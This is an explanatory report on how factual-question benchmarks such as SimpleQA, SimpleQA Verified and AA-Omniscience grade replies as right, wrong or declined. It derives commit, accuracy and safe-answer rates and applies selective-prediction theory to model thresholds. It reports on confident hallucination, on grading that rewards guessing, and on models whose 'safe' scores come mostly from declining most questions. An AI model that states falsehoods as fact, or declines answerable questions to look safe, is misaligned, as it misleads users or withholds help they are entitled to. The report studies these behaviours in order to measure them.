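# Willingness to answer and accuracy in language model evaluations: telling confident errors from refusals and hedges

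## What can a model do with a question, and what do evaluations count?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce fluent text on almost any subject, including subjects on which they have no reliable information. Researchers call it a hallucination when a model presents a false statement as confidently as a true one. To measure how often this happens, they give a model a fixed list of factual questions, compare each reply with a known answer, and tally the results. The choice of what to count matters because a model can avoid false statements either by getting more questions right or by answering fewer of them.

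Take a football question. Which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the men's World Cup in 2022? The answer is Wout Weghorst. A model can name Weghorst. It can flatly name Virgil van Dijk, which is a confident hallucination, meaning a false answer stated as fact without any warning that it may be wrong. It can hedge, either by marking its answer as uncertain or by offering several, for instance by naming Weghorst and adding that van Dijk may have scored too. Or it can decline and reply that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention. (Models also decline questions because a rule forbids the answer, whatever they know. That is a policy refusal, and football rarely provokes one.)

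Ordinary grading marks each reply right or wrong. The first reply earns a point and the other three earn nothing, although someone who trusts the van Dijk reply now believes something false, and someone who reads "I don't know" is no worse off. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) calls this a "false dichotomy" and gives an example from a test named SimpleQA. The company's o4-mini model answered 24% of questions correctly and its newer GPT-5-thinking-mini 22%, so the older model scores slightly higher under right-or-wrong grading. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and abstained on 1%, while GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each matched the reference description of the subject in 38.80% of their replies. However, Llama hallucinated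 in 30.00% and Gemma in 58.67%, because Llama abstained more.

### Three grades instead of two

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) present SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in late 2024 and which grades every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct reply contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect reply contradicts the reference answer. A reply that neither contains the whole reference answer nor contradicts it counts as not attempted. Hedges have no separate grade, so the grader gives them one of these three according to what they contain.

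SimpleQA is deliberately narrow, with 4,326 short questions that each have a single answer that should not change over time. A question with two defensible answers would make the grades meaningless. A human trainer wrote each question and answer and linked a supporting web page. A second trainer then answered independently, and the question was kept only if the two answers agreed. The first trainer also checked four replies from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question if none of them was wrong. Because the questions were selected to be hard, a model's SimpleQA score does not estimate its everyday error rate.

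The grader is a version of ChatGPT that compares each reply with the reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. The reference answers are probably the larger source of noise. After a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, the team estimated that about 3% of the benchmark is faulty because the wording is ambiguous, reputable sources conflict, or a question has a second correct answer.

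Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found more problems, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions and corrected some answers, but kept the three grades. Scores have risen substantially since the original release. The best model Wei and colleagues tested, o1-preview, got 42.7% right, while Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on the Verified set. The comparison is rough because the Verified set is a different selection of questions.

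The grading scheme has lasted better than the questions, but evaluations that share its labels can apply them differently. *Cortex* (2026), a paper about storing documents in a model's parameters, still has its judge choose among the same three grades. Its instructions count incomplete answers as "incorrect", while the original instructions count some of them as "not attempted", such as a reply that names one of Barack Obama's two daughters and admits to being unsure of the other.

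### Five rates from three counts

Suppose a test has N questions, of which the model answers R correctly, answers W incorrectly and declines D. Each reply falls into exactly one of these categories, so R + W + D = N, and the other measures are calculated from these three counts.

The commit rate, C, is the share of all questions to which the model gives a definite answer, right or wrong. Accuracy on answered questions, A, is the share of those definite answers that are right. Overall accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, and the error rate is the share it answers incorrectly. The safe-answer rate is the share of all questions on which the model does not assert a falsehood, so it counts both right answers and abstentions.

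| Measure | From the counts | From C and A | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit rate (C) | (R + W) / N | C | attempt rate, answer rate, coverage, acceptance rate |
| Accuracy on answered questions (A) | R / (R + W) | A | correct given attempted, answered accuracy, reliable accuracy |
| Overall accuracy | R / N | C × A | overall correct, or plain "accuracy" |
| Error rate | W / N | C × (1 − A) | hallucination rate, wrong-commitment rate |
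| Safe-answer rate | (R + D) / N | 1 − C × (1 − A) | non-hallucination rate, truthfulness |

The third column follows from simple algebra. Multiplying C by A cancels R + W, the number of answers given, and leaves R / N. The wrong share of the answers given is 1 − A, so C × (1 − A) equals W / N by the same cancellation. The safe-answer rate is 1 − W / N.

For example, a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30 has a commit rate of 70%. Its accuracy on answered questions is 50 out of 70, or about 71%. Its overall accuracy is 50%, the product of those two rates. Its error rate is 20%, and its safe-answer rate is 80%.

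Two independent numbers are enough to calculate the rest. These can be C and A, or overall accuracy and the error rate, which add up to C. The error rate and the safe-answer rate are not enough, because each is one minus the other. If a model declines every question, A is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

Since every definite answer is either right or wrong, the error rate also equals C minus overall accuracy. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) applies this to models that spend longer reasoning about facts they don't have. Under the paper's assumptions, the information available to a model limits the share of questions it can answer correctly, and extra computation alone cannot raise that limit. Any answers beyond the limit must be wrong. If the limit is 40% and the model answers 90% of the questions, it must get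 at least 50% of all the questions wrong.

The identities hold for one model on one set of questions, but can be slightly off for averages across models. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, defines the same rates from raw counts and tests a prompting method that lets models abstain. Across eleven models, the mean commit rate was 87.6% and the mean accuracy on answered questions was 89.7%. Multiplying the mean commit rate by the mean error rate on answered questions (0.876 × 0.103) gives an overall error rate of 9.0%, but the reported mean is 8.9%. The figures differ because the reported mean averages the eleven models' separate products, which need not equal the product of the two means. The gap would be wider in a group of models that differed more.

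Some evaluations add a fourth bin. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has a grade for partially correct answers, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, separates hedges from both answers and clean refusals. C is well defined only once someone decides whether the responses in the extra bin count as definite answers.

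Questions without a right answer are easier to include in the scoring. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions on which every substantive option is false, so the model should abstain. Picking any of those options counts as wrong, so the formulas still apply, but even a perfect model can no longer reach 100% overall accuracy.

### The names are not standard

Anyone comparing published figures has to check the definitions first. Some measures differ only in name. Jackson and colleagues use "attempt rate" for what this report calls the commit rate, and *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "coverage or acceptance rate". Accuracy on answered questions is "correct given attempted" in SimpleQA, "reliable accuracy" in the survey, and "accuracy when committed" in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment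 under Uncertainty* (2026).

The term "coverage" can be confusing because it has two meanings. In selective prediction, the branch of machine learning that lets a system reject some of its inputs, it traditionally means the share of inputs the system answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses it for whether a reply to a question about an image includes the essential facts. A model could answer every question and still score badly on coverage in this second sense.

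"Hallucination rate" is the most ambiguous term because its denominator varies between sources. OpenAI and Şenol divide wrong answers by all questions, which gives 20% for the model in the worked example. Jackson and colleagues divide them by all replies that are not correct, so the same 20 wrong answers out of 50 such replies give 40%. Dividing by the number of answers given, which is how 1 − A is calculated, gives 29%.

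No published evaluation appears to use the exact phrase "safe-answer rate". *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study of advice about recurrent mouth ulcers, reports similarly named "safe-response rates" of 83.3% to 93.3% for five chatbots, but "safe" there means free of potential harm to the patient. A false but harmless remark could therefore count as safe in that study, though it would not under the definition above.

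The "non-hallucination rate" in *SSP-Bench* (2026) counts a refusal to answer as not hallucinating. Every model except the smallest scored between 85.6% and 92.9%. This rate alone doesn't show how many questions each model could answer correctly.

### Safe through knowledge, or through silence

The problem is older than the current benchmarks. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens to someone who smashes a mirror. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful. For this reason, the benchmark also measures whether each answer is informative. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. The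 remaining 37% got truthful but uninformative answers. The human participant answered 94% truthfully and 87% both truthfully and informatively.

SimpleQA offers a starker case. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from early 2024, got 5.1% of the questions right and 19.6% wrong, and did not attempt 75.3%. By the definition above, its safe-answer rate is 80.4%. Set next to the worked example and an invented model that always answers, it looks like this:

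| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | C | A | Safe-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model that always answers | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Worked example | 50% | 20% | 30% | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Haiku on SimpleQA | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 24.7% | 20.6% | 80.4% |

The last column is nearly constant while the share of right answers falls from 80% to about 5%. Claude 3 Haiku answered a quarter of the questions and got about four in five of those wrong. On the same test, GPT-4o answered far more questions correctly (38.2%), but its safe-answer rate was only 39.2% because it attempted almost every question.

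Reporting the commit rate, C, alongside the safe-answer rate removes the ambiguity. The safe-answer rate is overall accuracy plus the share of questions declined, which is 1 − C, so overall accuracy equals the safe-answer rate plus C minus 1. This gives 0.80 + 1.00 − 1, or 80%, for the invented model and 0.804 + 0.247 − 1, or 5.1%, for Claude 3 Haiku.

It also follows that a model's safe-answer rate is at least the share of questions it declines, and it can decline questions without knowing anything. According to the research group Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, when given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the 1,000 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Haiku's safe-answer rate was therefore at least 82%, however it answered the rest, and its overall accuracy could not exceed 18%.

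Epoch AI grades replies three ways but publishes only the share correct, so differences in how often models declined used to affect their scores directly. In August 2026 it began adding an instruction to guess, and the average share declined fell from 15% to under 1%. When models answer nearly every question, overall accuracy, accuracy on answered questions and the safe-answer rate are almost equal. The test now measures what a model can recall when told to guess, and no longer measures when it would otherwise have declined.

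## Why can willingness to answer and accuracy on the answers move separately?

Telling a model to guess makes it answer more questions without adding to its knowledge, so the commit rate and accuracy on answered questions can't both measure a single ability. On a given set of questions, three things determine both numbers. The first is knowledge, or how likely the model's best answer to each question is to be right. The second is discrimination, or how well the model's confidence separates the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. The third is the answering threshold, the probability of being right above which the model answers instead of abstaining.

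The confidence threshold above which a model answers is closer to a policy than to an ability like knowledge or discrimination (how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones). A developer or a line in the prompt can change the threshold without changing the model's knowledge.

### A worked example

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. Its best answer has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 60% on 20, 30% on another 20, and 5% on the last 20. Assume for now that the model's confidence in each answer equals that answer's chance of being right. If the model answers everything, it will get 38 + 12 + 6 + 1 = 57 questions right on average.

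With a threshold of 50%, the model answers the 60 questions in the first two groups and declines the rest. It gets about 50 right and 10 wrong. With a threshold of 90%, it answers only the first group and gets 38 right and 2 wrong. The table also includes a model with the same knowledge that declines 40 questions at random, and a model that knows much more. The more knowledgeable model answers every question, with a 97% chance of being right on 90 of them and a 5% chance on the other 10.

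| Model and policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | C | A | Safe-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, answers everything | 57 | 43 | 0 | 100% | 57% | 57% |
| First model, threshold 50% | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60% | 83% | 90% |
| First model, threshold 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 | 40% | 95% | 98% |
| First model, declines 40 at random | 34 | 26 | 40 | 60% | 57% | 74% |
| Second model, answers everything | 88 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 88% | 88% |

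In the first three rows only the threshold changes, and A rises each time C falls. As the threshold rises, it also removes more right answers for each wrong one. Going from no threshold to 50% removes 33 wrong answers and 7 right ones, which most users would accept. Going from 50% to 90% removes another 8 wrong answers and 12 right ones.

The random row and the 50% threshold row have the same commit rate and the same underlying knowledge, but A is 57% in the random row and 83% in the threshold row. The whole difference comes from discrimination. Declining at random removes right and wrong answers in proportion, so A stays at 57%, the same as when the model answered everything. The safe-answer rate still rises from 57% to 74%.

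The second model's safe-answer rate is close to the first model's at a 50% threshold (88% against 90%). But the second model answers all 100 questions and gets 88 right, while the first answers 60 and gets 50 right. The second model's greater knowledge makes C much higher and A slightly higher. Changing the first model's threshold could not have raised both.

### Chow's rule

Long before language models existed, engineers building systems to recognise printed characters worked out when a machine should decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow and describes what is now called Chow's rule, in which the system finds the most probable label for an input and rejects the input if that label's probability falls below a fixed threshold. The probability can be low because the input is ambiguous, as with a question about "the treaty",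 or because it resembles little or nothing in the training data, as with a question about the birthday of an obscure town councillor.

The threshold follows from the penalties for answering wrongly and for declining. Suppose a right answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and declining has a penalty of d, between 0 and 1. If the best answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p. Answering is therefore better than declining when 1 − p is less than d, or when p is greater than 1 − d. Someone who thinks "I don't know" is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer should want a threshold of 90%.

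Exam scoring leads to the same place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, consider a test on which a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. Answering then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when p is greater than L / (1 + L). Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points give thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and a guess with any chance at all of being right beats declining. (They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric.)

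Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows that under the best rejection rule, the error rate can be calculated from how rejections change with the threshold, without marking any answers. In the worked example, lowering the threshold from 90% to 50% adds 20 questions that the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly, so about 8 of the added answers will be wrong.

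This calculation requires true probabilities, but real systems only have estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of input. By the same logic, a language model that was overconfident about football and underconfident about chemistry would do better with a separate threshold for each subject.

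### The risk-coverage curve

It is often hard to say how bad a wrong answer is compared with a needless refusal. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to a human driver, where someone would have to decide how many needless handovers are as bad as one crash. An alternative is to leave that comparison open and look at every trade-off the system can offer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called this the risk-coverage trade-off.

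*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied the approach to modern image classifiers. In its system, a classifier picks a label and a selection function determines whether to release it. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk (1 − A) against coverage (C) as the threshold loosens.

For the first model in the worked example, the error rate among answers rises from 5% at 40% coverage to 17% at 60%, 30% at 80% and 43% at 100%. Geifman and El-Yaniv report a real network's results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network mislabelled about 6.5% of the test pictures when it had to label all of them. When it rejected about 4% of them, 4.9% of its remaining labels were wrong. When it rejected about 21%, 0.9% were wrong.

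Moving the threshold slides a model along its curve. This ties C to A: once the curve is given, choosing either number settles the other. A falls as C rises because a model with useful confidence answers its best questions first, so each further question it takes on is a worse bet than those already answered. (Measured curves are bumpier than this, since confidence never ranks questions perfectly and test sets are finite.)

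*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that three goals lead to the same kind of strategy: minimising total loss when declining carries a penalty, maximising coverage subject to a limit on risk, and minimising risk subject to a minimum coverage. In each case, the best strategy is to answer when the expected error is below some cut-off, and only the cut-off differs. A hospital that insists on at most 5% errors and a help desk that insists on answering 80% of queries can therefore use the same kind of system.

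The best policy can be to answer only some of the questions exactly at the cut-off. Suppose the first model in the worked example must keep errors to 10% of its answers. Answering only the 40 best questions gives an error rate of 5%, which is below the limit, but adding all 20 from the next group raises it to 17%. The best policy is to answer the 40 and a random third of the 20, which gives a commit rate of about 47% and an accuracy of exactly 90%.

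### What moves the curve

A system can use its confidence scores to choose which questions to answer even if the scores are badly off as probabilities. As Geifman and El-Yaniv point out, the curve depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the model in the worked example reported confidences of 99%, 85%, 70% and 60% for its four groups instead of 95%, 60%, 30% and 5%. The order and the curve would stay the same, but with a threshold of 50% the model would now answer every question and get 43 wrong instead of 10. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of right answers, affects where a given threshold falls on the curve, while discrimination affects the curve itself.

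Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores for the same network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One score was the network's highest output. The other came from running the network many times with parts of it randomly switched off and measuring how much the output varied. The network had the same knowledge and answered 60% of the time with either score, but 10% of its answers were wrong with the first and more than 20% with the second.

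*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares each system with an ideal one that gives the same answers but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If a model would get a share F of all questions right when answering everything, the highest accuracy it could reach at commit rate C is 100% until C reaches F, and F / C after that. In the worked example, F is 57%, so perfect ranking at a commit rate of 60% would give an accuracy of 57 / 60, or 95%, while the model gets 83%.

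That gap of 12 points exists even though the model's confidence was, by assumption, perfectly calibrated. Its confidence scores correctly predict that about 12 of the 20 questions in the second group will be answered right, but they don't show which 12. If finer confidence scores split those 20 into 12 questions at 95% and 8 at 7.5%, the model would still get 12 of the 20 right on average, so its knowledge would be the same. But with a threshold of 90%, it would now answer 52 questions instead of 40, which raises the commit rate while accuracy on the answers, A, stays at 95%.

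Rabanser and Papernot break the gap into five parts: noise in the questions, limits on what the model can represent, ranking errors, the statistical uncertainty of a finite test, and a remainder for imperfect training and for inputs that differ from the training data. They show that recalibrating the scores without changing their order does not change the gap. In tests with three image networks, temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that can reorder the scores a little, made confidence match accuracy more closely but left the gap largely unchanged. Combining five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. However, a group of networks also picks different labels from a single network, so some of that improvement may come from more accurate labels rather than from better separating right answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the parts are hard to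 separate when a method changes several at once.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty by holding the answers fixed. They had Qwen3-14B, an open language model, write one candidate answer to each of 2,000 trivia questions, then tested two filters for choosing which candidates to release. For the baseline filter, they asked the original model whether each candidate was true and converted its response into a calibrated probability. The other filter was a selector, a copy of the model trained on 8,000 examples of right and wrong answers to predict whether an answer was right.

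The underlying answers were the same, but the selector raised the commit rate from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of released answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. A measure of how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones rose from 0.779 to 0.852, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The averages combine two different effects. At the 65% threshold, the two filters released answers to about 40% and 41% of the questions, but 16.2% of the selector's answers were wrong, compared with 23.0% of the baseline's. This is the clearer evidence that the selector is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all of the increase in the commit rate comes from the 85% threshold, where the selector released about 21% of its answers and the baseline released only two out of 2,000, because its scores almost never got that high.

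Terven and colleagues also checked whether the selector had won merely by seeing more marked answers. They used the same 8,000 examples to rescale the baseline's scores, without letting the rescaling change the order. The result was a commit rate of 20.1% and an error rate among answers of 23.0%, practically the same as before. That is what the theory predicts. (The grading required an exact match with a listed answer, which rejects some correct replies. Correcting the replies that a person reviewed made little difference to the comparison.)

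A curve also depends on the questions as much as on the model. On NQ-Open, a second set of questions, 43.0% of the answers the selector released were wrong, three times the rate on the trivia questions it had learned from. Rabanser and Papernot similarly found that the more they distorted test images, the further the curve fell below perfect ranking.

### Where is the threshold in a language model?

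Geifman and El-Yaniv's systems have a threshold that someone can read and set, but a chatbot usually doesn't. It generates "Wout Weghorst" or "I don't know" word by word in the same way, so an evaluator has to infer the threshold from its behavior. Wen and colleagues report that many abstention methods add an explicit confidence score and a cut-off, but they note that confidence is a poor guide to some reasons for declining, such as a question that has no answer or a request that conflicts with human values. The theory of selective prediction therefore fits ordinary factual questions best.

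Psychologists use signal detection theory to study perception. It separates an observer's sensitivity, which corresponds to discrimination, from the observer's criterion, which corresponds to the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to language models that must decide whether to act. On a test of when to call an external tool, two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, scored 0.65 and 0.64 on an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to cases where the tool is needed and cases where it isn't. Despite their similar scores, gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

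Dong and colleagues then measured 44 open models on questions about everyday physical situations, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. Within most model families, larger models had better sensitivity, but the criterion did not follow size in the same way. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B have the same number of parameters, but one leaned toward answering no and the other toward yes. If factual questions work the same way, a bigger model should tend to have a better curve, but we can't predict from its size where on the curve it will sit.

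Successive versions of a commercial model can differ in the same way. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested models on tasks that an AI agent should carry out and tasks that it should decline. Discrimination varied a lot between models, from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a scale where 0 means no discrimination. It barely changed between two generations of DeepSeek's model (1.27 to 1.32), but the criterion shifted clearly towards acting. The newer model had become more willing to act, which someone who looked only at how often it went ahead might have mistaken for a decline in its ability to recognise tasks it should decline.

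The wording of a prompt can also shift the criterion. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt stated what share were AI-written. Raising that stated share from 20% to 80% made the models more willing to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. It had no effect in the other 24, because the model was already giving the same answer to nearly every text. Changing the order of the answer options also shifted the criterion, with a smaller effect on sensitivity. A criterion measured with one prompt therefore depends on both the model and the prompt.

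Some settings that seem to act only as a threshold for giving an answer can also change the answer. One example is sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had three small models answer factual questions at seven temperatures to test whether temperature would shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. It changed both. At high temperatures, the models' confidence separated right from wrong answers better, but the answers were less accurate. One model's accuracy fell from 59.2% at the lowest temperature to 33.6% at the highest.

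### The same test with and without an instruction to guess

A single evaluation of a model gives one value of C and one of A, which is one point on the model's curve. If one model has a lower C and a higher A than another, the two may have the same curve with different thresholds, or they may have different curves. A second point for each model helps to tell these cases apart, and Kalai and colleagues provide one for two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini.

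They ran both models on SimpleQA twice. The first time, the models saw only the question. The second time, they also saw a note explaining that only correct answers earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. The published shares of right, wrong and declined questions give the other three columns. (The results without the note differ somewhat from those in OpenAI's 2025 post, which come from a separate run, but show the same pattern.)

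| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined | C | A | Safe-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 43.5% | 79.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 21.1% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 22.1% | 23.3% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99.5% | 20.3% | 20.7% |

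When given only the question, GPT-5-mini answered little more than a third of the questions, but its answers were right about twice as often as o4-mini's. o4-mini's overall accuracy was still 4.6 points higher. When told to guess, both models answered nearly everything and the differences almost disappeared, with GPT-5-mini 1.6 points ahead in overall accuracy. GPT-5-mini could evidently answer at least as many questions correctly as o4-mini, and the differences in the first run came mostly from its greater willingness to decline.

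The model also tended to decline questions it would have answered wrongly. Telling it to guess raised its commit rate by 61.7 points, from 36.8% to 98.5%, but raised the share of questions it answered correctly by only 5.8 points. About 9% of the extra answers were therefore right (5.8 / 61.7), compared with 43% of the answers it gave without that instruction. Guessing added roughly 250 right answers and 2,400 wrong ones.

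The 9% is an estimate that assumes GPT-5-mini did equally well in both runs on the questions it had originally answered. For o4-mini, whose commit rate hardly changed, the share of right answers moved by 0.4 points, which suggests how far off that assumption could be. An error of that size would put GPT-5-mini's figure between 8.8% and 10%, still far below 43%.

GPT-5-mini's 43% accuracy on the questions it answered is a little over halfway between what no discrimination and perfect discrimination would give at that commit rate. If it had declined the same number of questions at random, its accuracy on the rest would have been about 22%, the figure it got when answering nearly everything. If it had ranked its answers perfectly, its accuracy would have been 21.8 / 36.8, or about 59%, according to the formula from Rabanser and Papernot.

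Whether GPT-5-mini's threshold for answering was sensible depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Declining the extra questions as a group was the better choice unless the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a tenth of the benefit from a right one. But GPT-5-mini was still wrong more often than right on the questions it chose to answer. A well-calibrated model with a 50% threshold would be right at least half the time. Either GPT-5-mini's threshold was below 50% or it was overconfident, and these counts fit both explanations.

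The counts show even less about how well o4-mini can tell its good answers from its bad ones. It answered at least 97% of the questions in both runs, so both of its points lie at the far end of the curve, where a model that can tell them apart looks the same as one that can't. A prompt that made it decline half of the questions would show whether it can.

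## How are refusals and hedged answers told apart from wrong answers?

All these rates are based on counts from a grader, usually a second language model following written instructions, that sorts replies into right, wrong and declined. A plain answer or a plain "I don't know" is usually easy to classify. Whoever writes the instructions has to decide how to classify the replies in between, and that decision differs between benchmarks.

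Wei and colleagues use a question about the names of Barack Obama's children (Malia and Sasha) to explain SimpleQA's three grades to their grader. Haas and colleagues kept that question when they revised the instructions for SimpleQA Verified. The table below also covers AA-Omniscience, which has a fourth grade for partially correct answers. The AA-Omniscience instructions use other examples, so the grades in the last column come from applying its rules to the Obama question. The privacy refusal and the reply that opens with a disclaimer are invented, and their grades follow from the definitions.

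| Reply, in short | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Malia and Sasha, but I'd have to check | correct | correct | correct or not attempted |
| Perhaps James, but please confirm | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia, I'm not sure | incorrect | not attempted | not attempted |
| Malia | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect or partially correct |
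| One is Malia, I'm not sure about the other | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted |
| Which Obama do you mean? | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted |
| I can't discuss a politician's family | not attempted | not attempted | not attempted |
| I'm an AI and make mistakes. Malia and Sasha. | correct | correct | correct |

### Hedges on one answer and lists of several

Hedging a single answer doesn't change its grade under either version of the SimpleQA rules. The grade depends only on the name given, so "probably Malia and Sasha" is marked correct and "perhaps James" is marked incorrect. Disclaimers don't change the grade either. In Wei and colleagues' example, the James reply ends with a note that the model's information may be out of date, and it is still incorrect. A model therefore can't lower its error rate by adding a stock warning to every answer, and the SimpleQA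 error rate includes hedged errors as well as confident hallucinations.

The two versions differ on replies that name several candidates. Under the original rules, a wrong candidate counts as a contradiction even when the model hedges it, so a list that contains the right answer among wrong ones is incorrect. Under the revised rules, the grader judges the candidate the reply eventually settles on, and if it settles on none, the reply counts as not attempted. Haas and colleagues wanted to make sure that models never gain by listing guesses. But their change also makes the grading of lists with no final choice more lenient, since they now get the same grade as "I don't know".

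AA-Omniscience (Jackson et al.) gives more weight to an admission of ignorance. In one example, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The model replies that it isn't aware who did, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the reply still counts as not attempted. The instructions have no example of a reply that hedges on a single answer, so the grader has to decide whether "I'm not sure" amounts to "I don't know".

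### The wrong level of detail

Both versions of SimpleQA grade "Malia" alone as incorrect, but not a reply in which the model also says it is unsure of the name of Barack Obama's other daughter. The distinction makes sense because giving only one name implies that the answer is complete.

Numeric answers need their own grading rule. The original SimpleQA grader checks them to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference is 120k, then 124k is correct, 113k is incorrect, and "around 100k" counts as not attempted because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Haas and colleagues instead wrote an acceptable range into each numeric reference answer, though counts up to 50 generally still need an exact match. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference is 8,282 and any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 now passes, so a reply of 8,333 went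 from incorrect to correct. On the same 1,073 questions, rewriting the numeric reference answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1-score, which combines overall accuracy with accuracy on answered questions, from 56.5% to 58.4%.

AA-Omniscience's "partially correct" grade is for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but have the wrong level of detail. These answers earn no credit in overall accuracy but don't count as hallucinations. The boundary is hard to draw, even in the grading instructions. Under those instructions, "100.2 million" is correct where the reference is 100 million, because the two agree to the last significant figure, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct where the reference is 28 million, because it adds detail. "1.5" is incorrect where the reference is version 1.5.0 of a software library, because version numbers must match exactly.

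### Replies that contain no answer

A request for context counts as not attempted under all three sets of rules. But a wrong guess still counts as wrong when the model follows it with a question. For example, a response that suggests "Betsy and Olivia" and then asks whether that is right is graded "incorrect" on SimpleQA.

All three sets of rules also put policy refusals in the same class as "I don't know". A model that could give the names but follows a rule against discussing politicians' families therefore gets the same grade as a model that says it doesn't know because it can't give them.

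The hardest replies to classify are those that deny an answer exists. To find replies that the original grader graded inconsistently, Haas and colleagues ran it ten times on each reply with a lot of randomness, then read the replies whose grades varied most. One question asked how many years a character named Burt had worked in his department in the television series *Severance*. The reference answer is seven, but a model replied that the show doesn't give an exact number. This could be a way of declining or a false statement about the show. Under the revised rules, "Barack Obama does not have any children" is incorrect, while "I cannot find any information" about them is not attempted, and the *Severance* reply resembles both. Haas and colleagues added examples of this kind of evasion to the instructions so that the grader would consistently mark it as not attempted.

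Column headings can obscure the difference between hedging and not attempting a question. Cheng and colleagues, whose FACTS benchmark builds on the SimpleQA rules, call the share of questions not attempted the "hedging rate", and Haas and colleagues label it "Hedged". Under the SimpleQA rules, a model that hedges every answer but always names a single candidate would have a hedging rate of zero.

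### How much the convention matters

Suppose a model gives 100 replies. It answers 50 questions firmly and correctly, answers 20 firmly and wrongly, declines 10, and hedges on 20. Half of the hedged replies contain the right answer. The rates then depend on what the grader does with the hedges:

| Treatment of hedged replies | Right | Wrong | Declined | C | A | Safe-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
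| Count as not attempted | 50 | 20 | 30 | 70% | 71% | 80% |
| Count as firm answers | 60 | 30 | 10 | 90% | 67% | 70% |
| Credit if right, forgive if wrong | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 75% | 80% |
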